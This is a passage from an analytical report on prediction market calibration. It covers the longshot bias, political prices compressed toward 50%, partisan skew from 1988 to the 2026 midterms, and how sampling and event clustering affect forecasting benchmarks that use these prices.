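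A third method takes one price per contract per day. A Princeton senior thesis, *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), did this for 188,509 Polymarket contracts and found prices somewhat too close to 50%. Its overall estimate implies that a contract priced at 62.5 cents wins about 63.8% of the time, an error of 1.3 points, if we ignore any general lean toward yes or no.

Correcting an error of 7.3 points improves the expected Brier score by 0.0053, compared with 0.0002 for an error of 1.3 points and about 0.00002 for half a point. A program that only adjusts prices could therefore have a noticeable edge on one Polymarket test set and none on another. The mix of subjects may explain part of the difference between the error estimates. Crypto supplied 67% of the purchases in Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data but only about a third of the resolved contracts, so counting trades gives crypto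 much more weight than counting contracts does. None of the three methods exactly matches a typical benchmark, which usually takes one price per contract on a single date.

### Subjects, fees, experience and collateral

The bias also depends on the market's subject. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that longshots lost money and favorites made money in crypto and politics. Both of their main methods showed this, and all the confidence intervals excluded zero.

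| Subject | Longshots, per contract | Longshots, per dollar | Favorites, per contract | Favorites, per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto | −14.8% | −12.6% | +0.64% | +0.54% |
| Politics | −16.3% | −46.2% | +1.04% | +1.42% |
| Finance | −2.6% | −72.4% | +0.09% | +1.83% |
| Weather | −25.2% | +24.7% | +0.50% | +0.03% |
| Sports | +2.4% | +18.1% | −0.23% | +0.14% |

Sports contracts don't show the classic pattern. Their longshot returns are positive but can't be distinguished from zero, with an interval of −75% to +111% per dollar. The Princeton thesis found the bias in every subject, including sports, but it measured something different. It fitted a curve to daily prices across the whole range, while Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's returns cover only purchases below 10 cents or at 90 cents and above. Sports prices could be slightly too moderate in the middle of the range without cheap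 contracts being a bad buy.

Neither fees nor inexperience can fully explain the longshot losses. Longshots lost 5.2% per contract even in markets with no reported fee. The researchers also sorted accounts into five groups by past activity and time on the exchange, and all five lost money on longshots, from 38% per dollar in the least experienced group to 22% in the most experienced.

They also tested whether traders fail to correct high prices because doing so ties up too much cash. In an election with three candidates, a trader who wants to create and sell yes contracts on all of them normally has to put up $3. In some events Polymarket requires only $1 for all three, because exactly one candidate will win. If cash were the obstacle, longshot losses should be smaller in those events, but they were larger, at 25.8% per dollar against 9.8% elsewhere, and 7.8% per contract against 5.9%. This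 doesn't support the cash explanation, though it also doesn't prove that shared collateral makes prices worse, because the comparison is between different events.

The losses also don't seem to fall on a fixed group of gamblers. The 10% of accounts that had leaned most toward longshots in the past bought 26.6% of the next month's longshots, but they lost about as much per dollar as everyone else (22%, compared with 20%).

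### What a benchmark inherits from its sampling rule

If a benchmark designer draws Polymarket contracts at random, an event with 30 contracts gets, on average, 30 times the weight of an event with one. The test set therefore overrepresents any errors in the prices of events with many contracts.

This effect can change whether a forecaster appears to beat the market. Suppose one event has 20 contracts, each on whether a politician will use a particular phrase in a speech. Each contract has a price of 40 cents and a true chance of 30%, an error similar to the one Bartlett and O'Hara found in Kalshi's markets about a single company or person. Five other events have one contract each, priced at 40 cents with a true chance of 45%. A program makes forecasts only by subtracting 10 points from every price. Its expected edge over the price is +0.01 on each phrase contract and −0.02 on each of the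 others. Averaged over the 25 contracts, the edge is +0.004, so the program appears to beat the market. Averaged over the six events, the edge is −0.015.

Large events can also make a real edge look smaller. Suppose an AI system has an edge of 0.02 on 100 separate questions. If the designer adds 400 contracts on candidates with no chance, where the system's forecasts and the market prices are both near zero, the average edge drops to 0.004 even though the system forecasts as well as before.

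Taking one contract per event avoids these problems, but the choice of contract can bias the test set. Always taking the leading candidate removes nearly all the longshots and leaves mostly favorites, which tend to be underpriced, so a system that simply raises high prices would do well. The designer can avoid this by drawing a contract at random from each event, or by keeping all the contracts and averaging within each event first. *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) uses the second method on 21,697 daily temperature contracts, which belong to only 2,189 events.

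Requiring a minimum trading volume also changes the sample. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe sorted purchases by how much the contract had already traded. Longshots lost 28.7 cents per dollar in the quarter of purchases with the most prior trading and 4.1 cents in the quarter with the least. A benchmark that measures betting profit would therefore reward a system much more for avoiding longshots in heavily traded contracts than in lightly traded ones.

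### Why errors must be clustered by event

The weights determine what the average edge means. Related contracts cause a different problem when the designer needs to estimate how much of that edge could be luck.

Ignoring other candidates, the 2024 election had a Trump contract at 62 cents and a Harris contract at 38. If an AI system forecast 70% and 30%, Trump's win would give it an edge of 0.0544 on each contract, because the price and forecast for Harris are one minus those for Trump. Had Harris won, the edge would have been −0.1056 on both. The second contract adds no evidence, but a standard error that treats the two as independent shrinks anyway. In a benchmark made up entirely of such pairs, the true standard error would be about 41% larger than the reported one.

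Most related contracts overlap less than that. If each event has k contracts and the edges on any two of them have a correlation of r, a benchmark needs

1 + (k − 1)r

times as many contracts as it would if they were independent. By Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's calculation, detecting an edge of 0.02 takes about 350 independent questions. With ten contracts per event and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7 and the number rises to about 1,300. The correlation can also be negative. At most one outsider can win an election, so a system that marks all of them down can be badly wrong about only one, and accounting for this makes the estimate more precise.

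A clustered bootstrap handles both situations without a formula. The researcher draws events at random, with replacement, until she has as many as in the original data. She keeps all the contracts from each event she draws and recalculates the average edge. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the results shows how much the edge depends on which events were in the sample.

Clustering errors by event can make a large difference. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe had data on about 100 million longshot purchases, yet their interval for the loss per dollar, clustered by event, is 55 percentage points wide. A few events dominate the total. Leaving out the largest one reduces the loss from 19.35% to 15.8%, and leaving out the ten largest reduces it to 10.6%. In the Princeton thesis, the overall bias remained significant after clustering by event, but the bias at two of the time horizons did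 not. Le estimated how far prices are from win rates for many combinations of subject, time left and trade size. With errors clustered by event, about half of the variation among those estimates was noise.

Many benchmarks have far fewer contracts than any of these studies. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a paper about software for automated model selection, includes a test on 178 resolved Polymarket contracts. Low-priced contracts won less often than their prices implied, but the paper concludes that 178 contracts are too few to establish the bias.

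Even clustering by event can miss some of the dependence. Qin and Yang describe a higher level on Polymarket, the series, which groups related events. The series "2024 U.S. Elections" includes one event on who wins the presidency and another on who wins the popular vote. A system that was too confident in Harris would probably have lost on both, and a bootstrap that draws events separately would treat those losses as independent. For elections, the designer should draw whole series instead.

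## Prices by subject and time left: political markets too close to 50%

An average over a whole exchange mixes elections with sports, weather and crypto, so it can hide a large error in one of them. In a study published in PNAS in October 2026, Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues at Tel Aviv University compared 1,014,122 forecasts with the outcomes, looking separately at 12 subject areas. The forecasts came from Polymarket and Kalshi, from Manifold, where people trade with play money, and from Metaculus, where they submit probabilities instead of trading.

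### Good calibration, with exceptions

The forecasts were well calibrated overall. In the abstract, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, the researchers report that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. This held across the platforms and in many subjects. But the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reports in *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) that forecasts were too high for events related to military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for events related to elections.

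Pricing errors in opposite directions can cancel when subjects are pooled. Suppose conflict questions priced at 40% come true 30% of the time, and an equal number of election questions at the same price come true 50% of the time. Overall, 40% of the questions come true, so the market looks perfectly calibrated. But a program that subtracts ten points from every conflict price and adds ten to every election price has an expected edge of 0.01.

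The researchers also found good calibration after only a quarter of a contract's life. According to NEWSru.co.il, later forecasts were more accurate mainly because they better separated events that happened from events that didn't. *The knowability of the future*, apparently an earlier version of the paper, concluded that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The PNAS abstract is more modest, calling the forecasts informative estimates.

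Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects that calibration alone doesn't show that a market is informative. In his example, one market prices every sports team at 50%, while another declares each team certain to win or lose and is wrong in 1% of games. The second market is slightly less well calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.01 instead of 0.25.

Decker therefore compared the markets' Brier scores with those of other forecasts, including Uppsala University's forecast of combat deaths. The markets consistently beat all of them except sports betting odds, which are themselves market prices.

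Political market prices are poorly calibrated but carry a lot of information. Le split the Brier scores of Kalshi prices into their parts for six subjects. Politics had a calibration error of 0.024, while no other subject exceeded 0.001. But politics also had the best Brier score of the six, 0.119 compared with 0.185 for sports, because its prices were much better at separating events that happened from events that didn't (a resolution of 0.147 against 0.063).

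Perfectly correcting the calibration of political markets would lower their score from 0.119 to 0.095 without adding any information about the events. That improvement of 0.024 is nearly twice the 0.013 gap between market prices and the best language model in ForecastBench.

### Measuring compression with a regression

Le measures the error with a logistic regression. The logit of a probability p is ln[p/(1−p)], the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 0 at 50%, 0.85 at 70% and 2.20 at 90%, and it is negative below 50%. The regression is

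logit P(outcome = 1) = a + b · logit(price).

If a is 0 and b is 1, contracts win as often as their prices imply. The intercept a measures a lean toward yes or no. With a = 0.2 and b = 1, a 50-cent contract wins 55% of the time, and contracts at all other prices also win more often than their prices imply.

When the slope b is above 1 and a is near zero, prices are too close to 50%, so favorites win more often than their prices imply and longshots win less often. When b is below 1, prices are too extreme.

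Dickerson and colleagues found that election forecasts were generally too low, an error that resembles a positive intercept rather than a high slope. Le found no such general bias in Kalshi's political markets, where the average intercept was −0.006, so the two studies may describe different errors.

Le fitted the regression separately for each subject and time left until the contract closed. The Kalshi slopes for six of the nine time periods are below.

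| Subject | Last hour | 12–24 hours | 1–2 days | 2 days–1 week | 1 week–1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
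| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |

Political prices are too close to 50% in all six of these periods. The only exception among the nine is the period from one to three hours before closing, which has a slope of 0.93. Le attributes it to an unusual mix of contracts. Sports prices are close to calibrated within about a week of closing, but more than a month out they are as compressed toward 50% as political ones. Weather prices are too extreme in the last hour. With a slope of 0.69 and no intercept, a 90-cent weather contract wins only 82% of the time.

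These slopes don't describe the cheapest contracts, because Le excluded prices below 5 cents and above 95.

### What a 70-cent political contract is worth

With a = 0, the regression raises the odds to the power b. A price of 70 cents corresponds to odds of 7 to 3. Between two days and a month before closing, the political slope is 1.83, so the estimated probability is

0.70^1.83 / (0.70^1.83 + 0.30^1.83) = 0.825,

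or about 83%. The price is then 12.5 points too low. For comparison, the straight line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to all Kalshi contracts implies an error of only 0.6 points at 70 cents.

A forecaster who answers 82.5% has an expected Brier score of 0.1444, and the price has 0.1600. The expected edge is 0.0156, or about 10% of the price's score. (The slightly larger gain of 0.0169 in the Kalshi section came from rounding the probability to 83%.) The same calculation for other prices gives:

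| Price | Recalibrated price with b = 1.83 | Error in the price | Expected Brier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60 cents | 67.7% | 7.7 points | 0.0060 |
| 70 cents | 82.5% | 12.5 points | 0.0156 |
| 80 cents | 92.7% | 12.7 points | 0.0160 |
| 90 cents | 98.2% | 8.2 points | 0.0068 |
| 95 cents | 99.5% | 4.5 points | 0.0021 |

Prices below 50 cents mirror these, so a 30-cent contract wins 17.5% of the time and offers the same gain as a 70-cent one. The gain peaks near 75 cents, at about 0.017.

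To check that the regression formula wasn't creating the pattern, Le also fitted a curve that only had to rise with the price. At 75 cents, this curve gives a probability of 88.6% for politics, 77.6% for sports and 69.1% for weather. The regression, with b = 1.83, gives 88.2% for politics.

An AI system that merely moves political prices further from 50% would therefore appear to beat the market, even without the exact formula. On a question priced at 70 cents, any answer between 70% and 95% has a positive expected edge. A crude rule that multiplies every price's distance from 50% by 1.5 turns 70% into 80%, for an expected edge of 0.0150.

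A language model would get the same edge without seeing the price if it read the same news as the traders and favored the same outcomes, but gave probabilities further from 50%. By Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula, about 230 independent questions would be enough to detect this edge, compared with about 3,300 for the bias in 5-cent contracts.

Scoring against the price would instead penalize the answer of 82.5% by 0.0156.

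### How far the gain depends on the estimate

Le's data support several slopes besides 1.83, and some imply much smaller gains. The slope depends partly on how trades are weighted. The slopes above count a trade of 1,000 contracts 1,000 times as heavily as a trade of one. On Kalshi, large political trades took place at prices more compressed toward 50%. The slope was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. If every trade counts equally, the political slope between two days and a week before closing falls by 0.54, to about 1.29. At that slope, a 70-cent contract wins 75% of the time, and the gain shrinks from 0.0156 to 0.0024.

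Political prices were also too close to 50% on Polymarket, though less so than on Kalshi. The slope averaged 1.45 over the seven time periods for which Le trusts the data, compared with 1.61 on Kalshi. More than a month before closing, the Polymarket slope was only 1.08.

The contracts also differ between time periods, since a contract that opens on Monday and closes on Tuesday never has a month left. Le therefore repeated the analysis with four broader periods, using 2,859 Kalshi contracts that people traded in all four. The slope for political contracts was 1.34 in the last day, 1.24 from a day to a week out, 1.34 from a week to a month out and 1.63 more than a month out.

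| Political markets | Slope | Win rate at 70 cents | Expected Brier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, 2 days–1 week, weighted by contracts traded | 1.83 | 82.5% | 0.0156 |
| Kalshi, 2 days–1 week, each trade equal | about 1.29 | 75% | 0.0024 |
| Kalshi, 1 week–1 month, same contracts throughout | 1.34 | 76% | 0.0032 |
| Polymarket, 2 days–1 week | 2.08 | 85% | 0.0235 |
| Polymarket, over 1 month | 1.08 | 71% | 0.0002 |

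All five slopes are above 1, so the direction of the error is much more certain than its size. A benchmark usually takes one price per question, regardless of how much was traded at it, so its results may be closer to the second row than the first. A benchmark that averages prices weighted by trading volume would have results closer to the first row.

Requiring a minimum volume is unlikely to solve the problem, because Decker found that markets with more money in them were not systematically more accurate.

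The calculations also leave out the intercept, which averages almost zero in politics but varies by about 0.2 in either direction between groups of trades. With a slope of 1.83, contracts priced at 70 cents would win 79% of the time if the intercept were −0.2 and 85% if it were +0.2. Correcting an actual price therefore requires both the slope and the intercept.

Slopes also varied by topic within politics. Across the time periods, they ranged from 1.53 to 2.87 for contracts on the Electoral College, from 1.19 to 4.02 for governors' races, and from 0.54 to 1.64 for the Trump administration. Moving prices away from 50% would have made them more accurate for the first two topics, but less accurate for Trump administration contracts in the periods when the slope was below 1.

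### Noise and missing causes

Some of the differences between slopes are due to chance. Le divided the Kalshi trades into 216 groups by subject, time left and trade size, and a model using these three factors accounts for 87.3% of the variation in slopes. But the model has 72 parameters, and it also accounts for about 33% of the variation when the slopes are shuffled at random. Treating trades on the same event as related makes the standard errors roughly 50 times larger. About half of the variation is then estimation noise, and the three factors explain 46% of the variation.

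Politics still stands out after this correction. Its average slope is 0.107 above the mean for all subjects (95% interval 0.062 to 0.152), down from 0.156 before the correction. This difference is much smaller than the gaps between rows in the table of slopes, partly because it is calculated with small and large trades weighted equally.

The study describes the errors without establishing their causes. Le suggests that political markets attract people with strong opposing convictions, whose trades keep prices near 50%. This explanation resembles Manski's model, but the data can't be used to test it because they don't include traders' beliefs. Fees are a poor explanation because they were lower in politics, averaging 1.18 cents per contract, than in sports, where they averaged 1.33 cents and prices were far better calibrated for most of the period before closing.

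Because the pattern has no known cause, a benchmark can't assume it will last. Le's data end in December 2025, and Bürgi and colleagues found a weaker favorite–longshot bias on Kalshi in 2025 than in 2024.

### Time to expiry

The slope, averaged over all subjects and trade sizes, is 0.99 in the last hour before closing and 1.32 more than a month before. Le notes that this agrees with *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, in which Page and Clemen (2013) found that the favorite–longshot bias is worse when a contract has more time left until it expires. The cost of tying up money for months may partly explain this.

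Dickerson and colleagues found that prices were well calibrated after a quarter of a contract's life. This seems to conflict with the pattern above, but they measured time as a share of each contract's life rather than as time left. After a quarter of its life, a one-day contract has 18 hours left and a one-year contract has nine months. An average over both kinds can look well calibrated even if prices nine months out are too close to 50%.

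Benchmark designers often prefer questions with distant outcomes because a model is less likely to find the answer in the news. Moving the forecast from the market price away from 50% also tends to help most on these questions. By Le's slope, a 70-cent sports contract more than a month from closing wins about 81% of the time, so forecasting 81% instead of 70% has an expected gain of 0.013. In the last two days before closing, the slopes range from 0.90 to 1.10, and the gain is less than 0.0005. A system tested only on distant sports questions could therefore beat the price just by making more extreme forecasts, an advantage that disappears by the day of the game.

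### Disagreement over sports and weather

The evidence on sports and weather is less consistent than on politics. Le found an average slope of 1.06 for sports on Polymarket, which is close to good calibration. The Princeton thesis found prices somewhat too close to 50% in every subject, including sports. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe couldn't distinguish the returns on cheap sports contracts from zero.

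For weather, Le's low slopes near closing imply that unlikely outcomes are priced too low. He suggests that traders overreact to forecasts, so a prediction of a storm tomorrow moves the price too far. But Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that cheap weather contracts on Polymarket lost 25% on average when each contract counted equally, which implies that many were priced too high.

This could be because Le's weather data come from Kalshi and exclude prices below 5 cents, while the Polymarket figure combines all the times before closing. The Polymarket figure also becomes a gain of about 25% when each dollar counts equally. Qiu and Qiu report that the bias in Polymarket's temperature markets varies over time, which also makes a single correction for weather risky. A program that pushes every price away from 50% would probably score worse than the market on Kalshi's weather contracts in the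 final hour, where the slope is 0.69.

### Were bettors too confident in 2026?

*Betting Markets Overrate Favorites in Midterm Election Predictions* (2026), an article published on the news site El-Balad.com just before the US midterm elections of November 2026, reports contrary evidence on political markets. It describes an analysis, apparently by NBC News, which found that bettors had been too confident in the favorites in competitive primaries. If so, the slope in those races was below 1, and a system that moved prices further from 50% would have done worse than the market.

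The article gives no figures, doesn't name the primaries and doesn't explain how the analysts chose them. Their choice of primaries could produce the result. Suppose 100 favorites cost 70 cents each and 82 of them win, so their prices are too close to 50 cents. If an analyst counts only the 40 races that ended close, and these include 16 of the 18 upsets, the favorites in the sample won 60% of the time and look overpriced. Picking competitive races beforehand, for example from early polls, would avoid this problem.

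The evidence for overconfidence is therefore much weaker than Le's evidence for compression, but it concerns later races and primaries, which may behave differently from general elections. Primaries have more candidates and fewer polls, and voters can't rely on party labels.

Individual upsets are weak evidence either way. Even if 70-cent favorites win 82.5% of the time, more than one in six loses, and newspapers are more likely to write about those losses. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026), for example, quotes The Wall Street Journal on "big surprises" that year in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin.

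After the midterms, The New York Times made a broader comparison between markets and election forecasts based on polls and other indicators. According to an excerpt in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), the markets did no better than the forecasts for most of the race, but did better as Election Day neared and the polls became stale. A language model that repeated a published forecast would thus have done about as well as the market, or better, for most of the campaign.

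Kalshi and Polymarket both reported that the market favorite won 98% of the midterm races, according to the R Street Institute's *Prediction Markets Show America Needs More Election Competition* (2026). That figure doesn't show whether the prices were too close to 50% or too far from it. If the favorites cost 99 cents on average, they were overpriced by 1 point, but if they cost 90 cents, they were underpriced by 8 points, almost exactly what a slope of 1.83 predicts at that price.

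## US election markets: partisan skew from 1988 to the 2026 midterms

Partisan skew makes one party's candidates too expensive whether they are ahead or behind, unlike compression toward 50%, which makes favorites from either party too cheap. If contracts on Republicans all cost 5 cents too much, a Republican with a true chance of 70% costs 75 cents, and one with a true chance of 30% costs 35 cents. Partisan traders don't necessarily skew prices, although critics often infer a skew from the traders, who are mostly young men and, on Polymarket, often cryptocurrency enthusiasts.

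### When partisan traders bias the price

Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, use a simple model to link traders' politics to price bias. In this model, the error in the price is the average of the traders' own errors, weighted by how much money each one commits. Politics biases the price only if the money comes disproportionately from one side and those traders also let their politics affect their forecasts. The bias is roughly proportional to the product of these two factors.

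The idea that a minority of traders can keep prices accurate comes from research on the Iowa Electronic Markets, where each trader can invest at most $500. In 1988 only members of the University of Iowa could take part. Forsythe and colleagues (1992) studied that year's presidential market and found that traders tended to favor the candidate they supported, but the price was still accurate. Their explanation, the marginal-trader hypothesis, is that a small group of active, unbiased traders sets the price.

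Suppose a candidate has a 50% chance of winning, but Republican enthusiasts push the price of a contract that pays $1 if he wins up to 60 cents. An unbiased trader can sell to them at 60, with an expected profit of 10 cents per contract, and keep selling until the price falls back to 50. But if the enthusiasts have more money than the unbiased traders, the price stays too high. A cap on individual bets protects the market from one rich partisan, but it also limits how much unbiased traders can bet to correct the price.

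On PredictIt, which caps each trader at $850 per contract, traders tended to bet with their party. Crane and Strumpf obtained party registrations for traders in its 2016 presidential market. Registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Donald Trump, compared with 36% for registered Democrats. Those figures alone don't show that the price was biased, because partisan bets on the two sides can cancel each other out.

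### Errors in both directions, 2012 to 2022

In 2012, one trader on the exchange Intrade bet so heavily on Mitt Romney that the bets propped up Romney's price even as his campaign lost momentum, according to Bloomberg's *Experts Worry Election-Betting Markets Are Skewed Ahead of Vote*. Romney lost to Barack Obama. The trader made Intrade's price less accurate, unlike the small group that had kept the Iowa price accurate. Rothschild and Sethi (2016) analyzed Intrade's transactions and, by Crane and Strumpf's summary, found that prices leaned toward the views of the best-funded traders rather than the best-informed ones.

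In 2016 the error went the other way. Bettors favored Hillary Clinton, and Trump won. But the polls also overestimated Democrats that year. Croucher (2026), in *Midterm polls, prediction markets ride "blue wave" to death or glory*, cites Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, who estimates that the average public poll put Democrats two or three points too high in 2016, 2020 and 2024. Polls for the 2018 and 2022 midterms were fairly accurate. The 2016 bettors may simply have believed inaccurate polls, in which case their own politics had little to do with the error.

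In 2020 and 2022, bettors generally gave Republicans better chances than the leading statistical models did. Joe Biden won in 2020, and Democrats kept the Senate in 2022. Sethi found that betting on the models' forecasts would have been profitable in both years, but he stressed to Bloomberg that the results were very close.

The evidence of a Republican skew in 2020 is weaker than it looks. Crane and Vinson (2023), whose work Crane and Strumpf describe, tested a strategy of trading on FiveThirtyEight's poll-based forecasts. It would have beaten PredictIt's prices only on near-certain contracts, which the site's fees and betting limits kept below $1. Since the polls overstated support for Democrats that year, bettors may have been right to give Trump a better chance than the models did, even though he lost. Bettors' extra confidence in Republicans in 2022 is harder to defend, because the polls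 were accurate that year.

The political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien found that election markets can forecast worse than polls, a problem separate from partisan skew. Croucher describes their study of presidential betting back to 1880, which found that after scientific polling began, adding the election-eve market price to a poll-based forecast no longer improved it. When the price and the polls disagreed, adding the price tended to make the forecast worse. In an earlier study, forecasts from adjusted polls beat the Iowa exchange's prices 87% of the time, partly because traders overvalued longshots. Both studies predate Kalshi and Polymarket, whose prices may be more accurate.

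### 2024: a large bettor and a disagreement with the models

In the fall of 2024, prediction markets put Trump's chances 5 to 10 points above the leading poll-based models. Suspicion fell on Polymarket, where a French trader spent more than $45 million betting on Trump and pushed the price as high as 66 cents, according to Bloomberg. Sethi suggested that manipulation was the likely cause, but withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, after the trader's identity and motive became known.

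Crane and Strumpf compared prices from October 7 to November 5. Trump's chances averaged 59.5% on Polymarket, 2.4 points more than on Kalshi and one to two points more than at the betting exchange Betfair and UK bookmakers. They don't estimate how much of the gap the French trader caused. Even if the trader caused all of it and Kalshi's price was exactly right, the gap would raise Polymarket's expected Brier score by only 0.0006. A bias common to every exchange could be larger, and comparing the exchanges wouldn't reveal it.

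By then Polymarket's price had also become much harder to move. *The Anatomy of Polymarket* (Tsang and Yang, 2026) reconstructed the presidential market from blockchain records and estimated how far a given amount of net buying moved the price. The effect fell by a factor of about 50 between the early months and October. The huge bets on Trump that month drew many bets against him, so trading was heavy but the price did not become extreme. A lasting distortion of ten points is therefore unlikely, but one of two or three points is still possible.

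Kalshi gave Crane and Strumpf anonymized records of trading in its election markets. The traders were 86% male and half were under 30, which matches the critics' description. But the money didn't come from Republican areas. Weighted by dollars, the Republican vote share in the traders' home zip codes was only 28%.

People who made only one trade put 73% of their money in the main presidential contracts on Kamala Harris. Their preference for her may have come from loyalty or from a taste for longshots, since her contracts cost about 40 cents for most of the period. Across all their election bets, they lost 56 cents per dollar traded. People with more than 5,000 trades were 0.2% of users but supplied 79% of the volume. They put 64% of their money in the presidential contracts on Trump and made a small profit on their election trading.

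Active traders' positions also tracked local politics less closely. Among people who made ten or fewer trades, those whose home zip code voted 10 points more Republican put, on average, 5 points more of their money on Republican positions. Crane and Strumpf found no such relationship among people who made more than 100 trades, who supplied 93% of the volume, once they weighted trades by dollars.

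The zip-code evidence supports the marginal-trader hypothesis, but a zip code is a rough guide to one person's politics. A heavy trader in Manhattan may not share the neighbors' views. The heavy traders' profits don't prove that they were unbiased either, since bets on Trump made money whatever the reason for placing them. Republican positions drew 60% of Kalshi's election volume, but this is weak evidence of traders' politics. When a Trump buyer paying 60 cents is matched with a Harris buyer paying 40, 60% of the money is on Trump regardless of how either of them votes.

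In *Prediction Markets?*, Josh Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University judged the 2024 markets less favorably. They examined more than 2,500 political markets on the Iowa exchange, Kalshi, PredictIt and Polymarket during the last five weeks of the campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the correct outcome, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's.

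Much of that difference comes from the questions each market listed. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) explains that Kalshi and especially Polymarket listed many niche contracts, such as whether a candidate would say a particular word in a speech, and that these were the least accurate. After Clinton and Huang controlled for question type, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly in accuracy, though PredictIt was still more accurate than both. These percentages, like the exchanges' 98% figure for the 2026 midterms, can't show whether prices were biased.

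Clinton and Huang's comparison of prices across exchanges matters more for benchmarks. Contracts on the same outcome had different prices, and their daily changes were only weakly correlated. A Trump contract and a Harris contract should together have cost $1, but they didn't on 62 of the 65 days before the 2024 election. Opportunities to profit from such gaps peaked in the last two weeks, when heavy trading should have removed them.

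An AI's apparent lean can depend on which exchange the benchmark uses. From early October 2024, Trump's price averaged 59.5 cents on Polymarket but 53 cents on PredictIt. An AI that gave him a 56% chance would have seemed to favor Harris when compared with Polymarket and Trump when compared with PredictIt. If the benchmark scored forecasts by their squared error from the market price, a forecast of 53% would have received a perfect score of 0 against PredictIt but 0.0042 against Polymarket.

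### Does it matter that the favorite won?

Defenders of the markets reply that Trump was the favorite and won. *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (2025) compares Polymarket with the polls and supports the market's forecasts for 2024, though it warns that such markets can be manipulated. Crane and Strumpf found that every market beat every poll-based model on the national race in the final month. The table gives the average daily Brier scores for some of them, and what they would have been if Harris had won.

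| Forecaster | Average chance for Trump | Brier score | Score if Harris had won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 59.5% | 0.166 | 0.356 |
| Kalshi | 57.1% | 0.185 | 0.327 |
| PredictIt | 53% | 0.219 | about 0.28 |
| Poll-based models | 50–51% | 0.241–0.252 | about 0.25–0.26 |

The last column can be calculated from the others because the two possible scores for a forecast f differ by 2f − 1. If Harris had won, the ranking would have reversed. Polymarket scored best because it had the highest price on the winner, and it would have scored the same whether that price came from good information or from one wealthy trader's bets.

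Betting profits have the same weakness. Crane and Strumpf calculated that a trader who used a poll-based model to bet against Kalshi's national prices would have lost 92 to 100 cents of every dollar staked. That trader would have bet on Harris almost every day, so nearly all of the bets depended on one result. The seven battleground states add less evidence than seven independent results would, because Trump won all of them.

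The 19 Senate races that Kalshi listed are a better test, and there the markets' lead was small. Kalshi and Polymarket both scored 0.090, compared with 0.094 for FiveThirtyEight and 0.108 for The Economist's model. In 24 House districts, FiveThirtyEight beat Kalshi by 0.192 to 0.241, but Kalshi opened those contracts only six days before the election, and they attracted just $236,000 in total.

### The 2026 midterms

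Two days before the midterms of November 3, 2026, Kalshi's prices implied a 92% chance that Democrats would win the House and a 69% chance that they would win the Senate, while Polymarket's implied 94% and 72% (Croucher). By Election Day, Kalshi's price for a Democratic Senate had risen to about 74 cents (Wilson, 2026, *The House Won, Sort Of*). Democrats won both chambers.

Many of the close Senate races also went as traders expected, including Democratic wins in Texas and Ohio (Reuters, *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises*, 2026). The most prominent miss was the South Carolina Senate race, where the Democrat Annie Andrews beat the Republican Darline Graham. Both exchanges gave Graham a 70% chance of winning on the afternoon of the election (Reuters, *Democrat Andrews’ South Carolina midterm victory defies prediction markets odds*, 2026).

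*Prediction markets vs. polls* (Williams, 2026) reports that markets largely did better than late polls at identifying the winners of several key races. In a New York Times comparison with election forecasts, quoted by Political Wire, the markets had an advantage only near Election Day. Both comparisons measure accuracy and don't show whether the errors favored a party.

The limited evidence on direction suggests that prices may have been slightly too low for Democrats. In September, Yglesias (2026), in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?*, thought the markets were perhaps a little less optimistic about Democrats than the statistician Nate Silver's model. Democrats then won the Senate, and the South Carolina miss was also in their favor. This evidence is thin because a 74-cent favorite should usually win and a 70-cent favorite should lose three times out of ten.

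Some of the year's bigger surprises can't reveal a skew between the parties because they happened in primaries, where the candidates belong to the same party. In Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, Kalshi's traders gave a candidate named Hong a 95% chance of winning, but David Crowley won. One of Kalshi's founders replied that "5% is not 0%" (Fortune, 2026).

An upset in Brazil fits the idea of right-leaning traders better. On the morning of the presidential runoff in October, prices on both exchanges implied a roughly 80% chance of victory for Flávio Bolsonaro, the son of a right-wing former president. He lost to the left-wing incumbent, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. But one election in another country can't establish a skew in US prices.

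### Why one election can't reveal a skew

Suppose a Republican's contract costs 60 cents and her true chance of winning is 55%, so the price is 5 points too high. An AI that answers 55% has an expected squared error 0.05², or 0.0025, lower than the market's. Its error is lower than the market's if she loses (0.3025 against 0.36) but higher if she wins (0.2025 against 0.16). The AI therefore scores worse than the market 55% of the time, even though its probability is exactly right.

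Detecting this edge would take about 2,450 independent races, according to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula. With 50 competitive races every two years, it would take almost a century to collect that many.

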